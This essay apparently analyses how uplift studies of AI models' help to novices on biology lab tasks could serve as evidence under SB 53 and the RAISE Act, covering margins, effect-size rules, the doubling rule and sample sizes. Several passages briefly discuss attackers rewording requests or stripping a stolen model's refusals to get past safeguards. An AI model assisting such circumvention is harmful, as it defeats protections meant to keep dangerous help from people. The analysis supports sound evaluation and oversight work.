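The most direct test of "expert-level assistance" would randomly assign novices to get help from either the model or a human expert, then check whether those helped by the model do about as well. Amazon's closest equivalent was to have experts rate the model's instruction against that of an imagined educator with a doctorate and experience teaching technical subjects to non-experts. Those experts could easily have disagreed about what such a teacher would have said.

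In a hypothetical trial, three groups of 200 novices attempt a harmless laboratory task. The first group has only the internet. The second can also message a human specialist, and the third can also message the model through the same kind of text window. Based on a pilot, the researchers expect the specialist to raise the completion rate by about 30 percentage points. Before the trial, they register a margin of 15 points, so they will call the model "no worse" than the specialist only if they can rule out a shortfall of 15 points or more.

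In the internet-only group, 40 people (20 percent) finish, compared with 100 (50 percent) in the group with the specialist and 92 (46 percent) in the group with the model. The completion rate with the model is 4 points lower than with the specialist, and the 95 percent interval runs from about 14 points lower to 6 points higher. The whole interval is inside the margin, so the model passes. If the researchers had registered a margin of 10 points, the same results would have been inconclusive, which is why they have to fix the margin before they see the data.

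A margin is necessary because failing to find a difference doesn't show that two advisers are equally good. With only 20 people in each group, the difference between ten successes with the specialist and six with the model wouldn't be statistically significant, even though the model might be much worse. The internet-only group is necessary too. If 50 percent of those people had also finished, the specialist's help would have made no difference on this task, and matching it wouldn't show that the model gives expert-level help.

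The margin is partly a legal judgment. With a 15-point margin, a model could pass while providing as little as half of the specialist's benefit, and a developer could fairly argue that half of an expert's help isn't expert-level. The state would respond that the model's group improved by 26 points, compared with 30 for the specialist's group. A regulator could settle much of this argument in advance by recommending a margin, but it would also have to recommend what kind of expert to use for comparison. A graduate teaching assistant would be easier to match than a specialist with twenty years' experience, and a brilliant researcher who explains things badly might be even easier to match than the teaching assistant.

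Small details of the set-up could also decide the result. A chatbot answers in seconds at any hour, while a specialist may be unavailable. Researchers who want to compare only the quality of the advice could delay the model's replies and limit both advisers to the same hours. Those measuring how useful the help is in practice should leave out these limits, because speed and constant availability are part of what the model offers. Delayed replies would also make it harder for participants to guess which adviser they have, which matters because people's expectations of AI can affect how hard they try and how far they trust it. Amazon took a small step toward such blinding by hiding its model's identity behind the alias "FarSite".

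Even with more money, this design would have to use a harmless task, because nobody should hire specialists to coach hundreds of strangers through a weapons plan. The state would still have to connect that task to a weapon.

A cheaper version would use existing conversations. Specialists would answer a sample of the questions that novices sent to a model in an earlier trial, and other specialists would rate both sets of answers without knowing which came from the model. Amazon's study alone produced 6,829 conversations, though it would be safer to start with logs from a harmless laboratory trial. This version tests the quality reading without requiring anyone to finish a task, but it leaves out the follow-up questions that often help a good adviser discover what has gone wrong.

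Paskov and colleagues report that some uplift studies give the comparison group access to human experts, but they don't name those studies or give their results. The UK AI Security Institute's claim about laboratory troubleshooting may rest on a similar comparison.

### The version of the model

The definition of catastrophic risk covers development, storage, use and deployment, and a study of one version of a model may be relevant to only some of these activities. A thief who copied a stored model would get its trained refusals but not the company's filters, and could then try to train the refusals away. A trial of a version with neither refusals nor filters is therefore the best evidence about the risk from storage. It can also be relevant to development and internal use if employees work with that version.

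Tests of the version that customers can use, with all its protections, are better evidence of the risk from deployment. Suppose 46 percent of novices finish a task with the unprotected version, 24 percent with the released version and 20 percent with the internet alone. The 26-point gap between the unprotected version and the internet suggests what a thief could gain, and the 4-point gap between the released version and the internet suggests what a customer could gain. A developer that published only the 4-point gap would describe its public service accurately but omit the risk from theft. If an attorney general used the 26-point gap to describe ordinary customers, that would overstate the risk. To use the 26-point gap as evidence of the risk from storing the model, the state would also have to show that theft was foreseeable and likely enough to be material.

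The studies with novices differ in their safeguards. Hong and colleagues used models with the safety filters switched off, so their results are more relevant to storage and internal use. Switching off filters doesn't remove trained refusals, so a determined thief who removed those too might get more help than the participants did. Zhang and colleagues left the safeguards on, so their results are more relevant to deployment.

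The result of a test on the released version also depends on how hard participants try to get around its safeguards. Someone paid by the hour may give up after the first refusal, while an attacker could reword the request many times or copy someone else's method. A developer that wants to show that its safeguards make the remaining risk immaterial should give participants enough time and a reason to keep trying.

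SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". If a developer lets anyone download and modify a model, it is foreseeable that some people will remove the safeguards, so a study of the unprotected version bears on deployment as well as storage. Researchers would have to decide how capable an attacker to assume, because someone with a large budget and specialist data could also train the model to be better at biology. They could specify the attacker's computing power, data and expertise in advance, so that readers can judge whether the choice was reasonable.

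Under SB 53, giving a model to a third party mainly for evaluation isn't deployment. A company can therefore have an outside firm test an unprotected version before release without publishing a transparency report at that point. The result is still relevant under the statute, which also covers development, storage and use.

A study also has to identify the exact model version, because companies can change a model or its filters without announcing it. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that the same model had started refusing more requests while the team was preparing its experiment, and that the team could no longer get the earlier version. If a model changes during a trial, the result averages two versions. If it changes after the trial, the developer may be able to show that the result no longer describes its service, but the state can ask when the developer made the change and who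 used the model before then. In Amazon's study, the first results are evidence about the model the company had developed and stored before adding protections, and the retest is evidence about the model it later deployed.

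## How large and how certain an effect would have to be

SB 53 and the RAISE Act give numbers for casualties, property damage, computing power and revenue, but not for how much a model has to help. In AGORA's copy of SB 53, the risk has to be "material", and the developer's activity has to "materially contribute" to the harm. These words exclude trivial effects, but a judge couldn't tell from them whether a gain of 5 percentage points is trivial. A regulator or court relying on an uplift study would have to choose a rule for effect size or accept one from an expert witness.

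### Five candidate rules

The table applies five possible rules to the eight-week laboratory trial, in which novices had internet access with or without AI models. The 10-point and 10 percent figures are only illustrations.

| Rule | Growing cells (69% with models, 55% without) | All three core tasks (5.2% with models, 6.6% without) |
|---|---|---|
| Any statistically significant gain | Not met (P = 0.059) | Not met |
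| A gain of at least 10 percentage points | Met by the observed 14 points, though the true gain could be smaller | Not met |
| A doubling | Not met (1.25 times) | Not met (0.79 times) |
| An expert's success rate | Unknown, because the trial had no expert group | Unknown, for the same reason |
| A success rate with models of at least 10% | Met | Not met |

Statistical significance depends on the size of the study as well as the size of the effect, so the simplest rule, counting any significant gain, could include very small ones. With about 25,600 people in each group, researchers would usually detect a rise from 20 to 21 percent, which few people would call material. Significance can also depend on the choice of test. In the eight-week trial, 53 of the 77 people with models grew cells, compared with 42 of the 76 without them. Hong and colleagues first registered a test that would have given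 a P value of about 0.04 for this result, below the usual threshold of 0.05. Before learning who was in which group, they switched to a test better suited to small counts, which gave 0.059. The switch was sensible, but whether a model's help is material shouldn't depend on it.

Setting a minimum gain in advance helps screen out trivial effects. Amazon required a gain to be both statistically significant and at least 10 percent of the scale's range. But the 10 percent applies to the observed gain, so a gain of 1.2 points on Amazon's 11-point scale, with an interval from 0.2 to 2.2, would pass even though the true gain could easily be less than one point.

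The same minimum can also be far too high on another scale. Gupta and colleagues applied the 10 percent rule to experts' estimates, on a scale of 0 to 100 percent, of a plan's chance of causing mass casualties. If a model raised that chance from 1 percent to 9 percent, the 8-point gain would fall below the minimum, although the plan would be nine times as likely to cause mass casualties. A minimum therefore has to suit the outcome being measured, and a regulator should ask how the developer chose it.

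A rule that people using the model must reach an expert's score fits the performance reading of "expert-level", but it doesn't measure uplift. If experts score 31 percent, a model that moves novices from 30 to 32 percent passes, while one that moves them from 2 to 28 percent fails. The rule also needs a condition on how much of the improvement came from the model.

An absolute success rate is the measure most closely tied to public safety, which depends on how many people can do something dangerous. The right threshold depends on how many would try. If 3 percent of attempts succeed, ten attempts will probably produce no successes, but a thousand will produce about 30. A rule based on an absolute rate also needs a comparison group, since most of the 69 percent who grew cells with models would probably have done so without them. Low rates are also hard to measure. Four people with models completed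 the core sequence, which is a success rate of 5.2 percent, with a 95 percent interval from about 2 to 13 percent.

### Ratios when success is rare

Tripling a success rate from 1 to 3 percent adds 20 successes for every thousand people who try, while tripling it from 20 to 60 percent adds 400.

Ratios based on rare successes are also unstable. Suppose each group has 100 people, and one person succeeds without the model while three succeed with it. The ratio is 3, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.3 to 28, and one more success in the comparison group would cut the ratio to 1.5. With 20 successes against 60, the ratio is still 3, but the interval is about 2.0 to 4.6.

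A difference in percentage points can make an effect look too small. A rise in the success rate from 0.1 to 1.1 percent is only one point, but eleven times as many people can then do the task. If the task is the hardest part of making a weapon, that increase may account for most of the danger. A court should insist on seeing both success rates so that it can calculate the ratio and the difference.

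### The doubling rule in toxic-injury cases

Courts have some experience judging whether an effect is large enough, from lawsuits over chemicals and drugs. Plaintiffs often have studies showing that the substance causes a disease in some people, but they also have to show that it probably caused their own illness. Some courts decide this by asking whether exposure more than doubles the risk.

Suppose 10 in every 1,000 unexposed people develop a disease, and 25 in every 1,000 exposed people do. The risk ratio, R, is 2.5. Of the 25 cases among exposed people, 15 are extra, so exposure accounts for 60 percent of them. In general, the share of cases due to the exposure is:

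(R − 1) / R

The share is one half when R is 2. When R is higher, the exposure more likely than not caused the disease in a randomly chosen exposed patient, which matches the civil burden of proof.

Green, Freedman and Gordis (2011) explain this reasoning and its limits in *Reference Guide on Epidemiology*, a chapter in the third edition of the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, which judges use to assess scientific testimony. They stress that the threshold isn't part of epidemiology. Courts and commentators devised it to apply studies of groups to a legal question about one person.

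The leading case for the rule, *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1995), applied California law. Families blamed a morning-sickness drug for birth defects, and the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit held that they had to show that the drug more than doubled the risk, though a study with a smaller ratio could be combined with other evidence. Schachtman Law's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks* also lists *Pozefsky v. Baxter Healthcare* (2001), in which a federal court in New York excluded an expert's opinion and said that sufficient epidemiological evidence requires a ratio above 2. Federal decisions like these don't bind the state courts of California or New York.

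Other courts have refused to treat 2 as a fixed line. Green and colleagues cite *Magistrini v. One Hour Martinizing Dry Cleaning* (2002), in which a federal court in New Jersey treated the figure more as one piece of evidence than as "a password to a finding of causation." In *Miller v. Pfizer* (2002), a federal court in Kansas rejected the threshold and recognized that even a ratio above 2 may not be enough. The Ninth Circuit itself, applying Washington law in the *Hanford Nuclear Reservation* litigation (2002), recognized that facts about the individual can change the probability of causation.

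Ruling out other causes is one way to win with a smaller ratio. Green and colleagues give the example of a disease in which genetics causes half the ordinary cases. If tests rule out genetics for a patient, a ratio above 1.5 might be enough.

Lawyers should check the 2011 text before quoting it in court, because there is a new edition by Kagan, Kaye and colleagues (2025). The Federal Judicial Center's page *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence, Fourth Edition* says that every guide from the previous edition has new authors or extensive revisions. But Schachtman Law's *The 4th Reference Manual's Treatment of Genetic Causes of Disease* criticizes the epidemiology chapter and finds that a lot of it carries over from the third edition.

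### Applying the formula to an uplift study

The eight-week trial's pooled estimate was that mid-2025 models multiplied a novice's chance of success on a typical laboratory task by 1.42. If someone like the participants succeeded at such a task with a model's help, the formula gives a chance of 0.42 / 1.42, or about 30 percent, that the person would have failed without it, which is well short of one half.

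The estimate is uncertain, however, with a credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A ratio of 2.62 would put the share at 62 percent. A rough calculation from the interval gives about a 13 percent probability that the true ratio is above 2. The trial therefore suggests that the models didn't double novices' success, but it doesn't rule out that they did.

The formula also depends on assumptions that Green and colleagues set out for diseases, and several of them are doubtful for chatbots:

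- **The person resembles the people in the study.** A ratio is an average. One article that Green and colleagues quote notes that a 1.5-fold risk may consist of a fivefold risk for a tenth of the population and a 1.1-fold risk for everyone else. If a model's help were spread like that, the formula would give 80 percent for the tenth who benefited most and 9 percent for the others. An attacker's conversation logs might show which group he belonged to.
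- **The exposure doesn't protect anyone.** A chatbot can lead people astray as well as help them. Suppose 20 of 100 people would succeed alone. With the model, ten who would have failed succeed, but eight who would have succeeded fail. The total is 22, the ratio is 1.1, and the formula gives 9 percent. In fact, ten of the 22 successes, or 45 percent, are due to the model. This could matter for assembling DNA, where the models often supplied wrong sequences.
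- **The exposure doesn't merely speed things up.** In the eight-week trial, people with models succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier. Someone who finishes in the eighth week instead of the ninth counts as an extra success only because the trial lasted eight weeks. But a few days could still matter if they let an attacker finish before the police arrive.
- **The exposure acts independently of other causes.** Smoking multiplies the risk of lung cancer by about 10 and asbestos by about 5, but together they multiply it by 50 to 60. A model might similarly be of little use to a novice alone and of great use to one with a skilled friend, in which case a trial of isolated novices would give the wrong ratio.

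Ruling out other explanations could help the state here too. With a ratio of 1.42, the state would have to rule out about 58 percent of the ways a person like the attacker might have succeeded without the model for the model's share to reach one half. Logs showing that he had tried and failed for months before opening the chatbot would be good evidence for ruling them out.

### Why test and plan scores don't fit

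The formula is for counts of events, such as people falling ill or finishing a task, not for scores on a written plan. In Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4, people with the model earned 63 percent of the points and people with only the internet earned 25 percent. The ratio is about 2.5, for which the formula gives 60 percent, but that is a share of the points earned by people with the model. It doesn't mean that 60 percent of successful attacks would be due to the model, because none of the plans would have worked.

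The ratio of two scores also depends on where the scale starts. If the graders had given everyone another 20 points for answering in complete sentences, the same plans would have scored 83 and 45, and the ratio would have dropped to about 1.8, below the doubling threshold.

The formula can be applied to correct answers on a knowledge test, because they are events. Zhang and colleagues found that models raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent. By the formula, about 70 percent of the correct answers that novices gave with models were ones they would otherwise have missed. But answering a test question correctly is far from carrying out an attack. The 70 percent figure also depends on how the test is scored. The researchers scored some tests a second way, by how many statements a person would have to add or remove to reach the right answer. A nearly right answer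 scores well on that measure but gets no credit under strict scoring.

An expert witness could also exaggerate the result by putting an odds ratio, such as the study's figure of 4.16, into the formula, which uses a ratio of probabilities. The two ratios are close when success is rare but can differ widely when it is common. For growing cells, the odds ratio is about 1.8 and the ratio of probabilities is 1.25, so using the odds ratio would give 44 percent instead of the correct 20 percent.

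### "Materially contribute" may ask for less

The doubling rule helps a court decide whether an exposure caused an injury that a particular person has already suffered. SB 53 and the RAISE Act instead define a risk to the public, which can exist before anyone is hurt. A chemical that raises the risk of cancer by 40 percent could cause hundreds of cases, and a regulator would be unlikely to ignore it just because no single patient could prove that it caused her cancer.

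Personal-injury law is a closer comparison after an attack, but even then "materially contribute" may require less than a doubling. California's civil courts ask whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in causing the harm. The standard jury instruction describes this as a factor that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial, but it doesn't have to be the only cause.

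In *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois* (1997), the California Supreme Court applied the test to a cancer patient exposed to asbestos from many products. He had to show, to a reasonable medical probability, that exposure to the defendant's product was a substantial factor in contributing to his total dose, and so to his risk of cancer. He didn't have to show whose fibers started the tumor. If an attacker learned something useful from each of three chatbots, the state could similarly argue that each contributed to the attack, even if none doubled his chance of success.

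The developer would have a good answer, because the substantial-factor test usually still requires that the harm wouldn't have happened without the defendant's conduct. The same court said so in *Viner v. Sweet* (2003), with an exception for independent causes that would each have been enough to cause the harm alone. *Rutherford* also dealt with the special difficulty of tracing asbestos fibers. A developer with logs of exactly what its model wrote to the attacker could argue that its case raises no similar difficulty.

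Neither statute directs courts to use the substantial-factor test. But the legislators wrote "contribute" rather than "cause", and the earlier version of New York's act used "caused or materially enabled", which sounds more demanding. The statutes are probably better read as allowing a contribution to be material without being decisive. If so, a 1.42-fold increase in success at a necessary and difficult step could qualify, though the developer would dispute whether any task in the trial was both necessary and difficult.

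### How many people a trial needs

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a new model doubles the rate at which novices complete the core laboratory sequence. In the eight-week trial, 6.6 percent of the internet-only group completed it, so a doubling would be 13.2 percent. Researchers usually want at least an 80 percent chance of detecting such an effect if it exists, which they call 80 percent power, and test at the 5 percent level. A standard approximation for the number of people in each group is:

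n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' success rates, 1.96 comes from the 5 percent significance level, and 0.84 comes from the 80 percent power. With success rates of 0.066 and 0.132, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.1762 / 0.00436, or about 317 people in each group and 634 in all. The largest laboratory trial had 153 participants and cost $1.9 million. If costs grew in proportion, a trial with 634 would cost about $8 million.

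The trial was small for this purpose because its planners expected far more people to finish. Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling. They used a one-sided test, which makes an effect easier to detect. The regulator's trial would need about 250 people in each group with such a test.

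The required sample size rises quickly when success is rarer or the effect is smaller. Detecting a doubling from 20 to 40 percent takes about 80 people in each group, but detecting a doubling from 1 to 2 percent takes about 2,300. Detecting a 1.42-fold increase from 6.6 percent takes about 1,500. A rule that required a statistically significant increase in how many people complete a very hard task would let almost every model pass, because nobody could afford a large enough trial.

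Researchers can get more information from fewer people by measuring progress that more of them make, such as the number of steps they complete, but this progress is further from a finished weapon. Researchers could also give participants longer than eight weeks, which would probably raise the success rate in both groups and make a difference easier to detect.

### What each side needs from an interval

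Once a regulator or court has chosen a minimum effect, a study can settle the dispute only if its whole confidence interval lies on one side of that minimum. An interval entirely above it supports the party alleging a risk, while one entirely below it supports a developer's claim that its model gives no material uplift.

The hypothetical study in the first section had 200 participants, and 30 percent succeeded with the chatbot and 20 percent without it. The table adds larger versions of that study and sets the minimum effect at 10 percentage points.

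| Participants | Success without the model | Success with it | 95% interval for the gain, in points | Who can rely on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20% | 30% | −2 to 22 | Neither side |
| 800 | 20% | 30% | 4 to 16 | Neither side |
| 800 | 20% | 40% | 14 to 26 | The state |
| 800 | 20% | 21% | −5 to 7 | The developer |

The results in the first and last rows are both statistically non-significant, but only the last supports a claim that the model adds little. The first is also compatible with a gain of 22 points, more than twice the minimum. The second result is significant, so it shows that the model helps, but not that the help reaches the minimum.

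Whether the minimum effect is set as a difference or a ratio can determine whether a developer can say that a trial ruled it out. For the core sequence in the eight-week trial, the interval for the difference runs from about 10 points lower with models to 7 points higher. If the minimum were a 10-point gain, the developer could say that the trial had ruled it out. The developer couldn't say this if the minimum were a doubling, because the interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes a doubling. A regulator therefore has to set the scale as well as the number before anyone sees the results.

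Green and colleagues call it a common error to equate the significance level with the civil burden of proof. The gain for growing cells was about 14 points, with an interval from −2 to 29 points. An analyst who started with no view would put the probability that the true gain exceeds 10 points at about two in three. A court could find a gain that large more likely than not, even though the lower end of the interval is far below the 10-point minimum.

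If the state has to prove that a model poses a catastrophic risk, the developer doesn't need a favorable interval, because it can point out that an inconclusive study leaves the state short of evidence. But if the developer announces that its study "shows no material uplift" when the upper end of the interval is above any sensible minimum for material uplift, the statement could be misleading.

### From one stage to mass harm

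Even a large and certain gain at one stage of making a weapon doesn't carry over unchanged to the chance of mass harm. Suppose 10,000 people attempt a four-stage attack. Half of them produce a sensible plan (5,000 people), a fifth of those get the materials (1,000), 5 percent of those make the weapon (50), and a tenth of those release it successfully (5).

Now suppose a model doubles the success rate at making the weapon, from 5 to 10 percent, so that 100 people succeed instead of 50. If the extra 50 are as good at the last stage as the others, the number of successful attacks also doubles, from five to ten. But people who needed the model to make the weapon may also be less capable of releasing it. If only 4 percent of them manage it, they add two attacks, and the total rises by 40 percent, from five to seven. The gain of 5 percentage points at making the weapon then raises the success rate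 of the whole chain by 0.02 percentage points.

The overall effect can also be larger than the effect at any one stage. If a model raises the success rate at each of the four stages by a fifth, it roughly doubles the number of attacks, because 1.2 to the fourth power is about 2.07. A study that tested each stage separately might find no material uplift at any of them and miss the combined effect.

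The eight-week trial shows that multiplying the success rates for separate stages can give badly wrong results. Participants had to grow cells before they could produce the virus, so anyone who both assembled the DNA and produced the virus had completed the core sequence. If success at one had been unrelated to success at the other, about four of the 153 participants would have been expected to do both. Nine did, presumably because the same capable or persistent people tended to succeed at both. Multiplying the rates would also have suggested that models raised completion by about 30 percent, when slightly fewer people finished with models than without them. That reversal could be due to chance because so few people finished, but an expert who multiplied stage results in court would have to explain why the stages were independent.

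The state's safest approach is to measure several linked stages in the same people. If that is impossible, its expert should explain how success at one stage affects the next and show how the answer changes under other assumptions. Neither approach would show how many people would be hurt, because a successful release could injure a few people or thousands.

### Selective reporting

All of these rules depend on the published result being typical of what the researchers found. Suppose a company runs five trials like the invented one with 200 participants, and its model really adds 10 percentage points. The results will vary by chance, so if the company publishes only the smallest gain, it will report about 3 points on average. A critic who ran the same five trials and published only the largest gain would report about 17. Either result would mislead a court, even if the published trial had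 no flaws.

Registering trials in advance helps, but it reveals unpublished ones only if outsiders can see the register. Independence also matters, and Hong and colleagues received funding from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers. The forum had one representative on the advisory board that authorized publication, although funders had no authority over the trial's design or conduct. The team published the trial and released its analysis code, so other statisticians can check the calculations.

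STREAM, the reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues published in August 2025, addresses part of the problem. They consulted 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies, and produced a three-page template for developers to fill in. The standard covers what a company tested, how it ran the tests and how the results affected its decisions. According to Gupta and colleagues, McCaslin's team compared existing model reports with the STREAM criteria and found that none met them all.

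STREAM is voluntary. It began with chemical and biological tests of models, so for trials with people it would need to cover more details, such as how many participants dropped out of each group. It also can't reveal a trial that a company never mentions. New York's office could fill that gap by requiring developers to list every uplift study they start, including the ones they abandon, with the minimum effect they chose and when they chose it.
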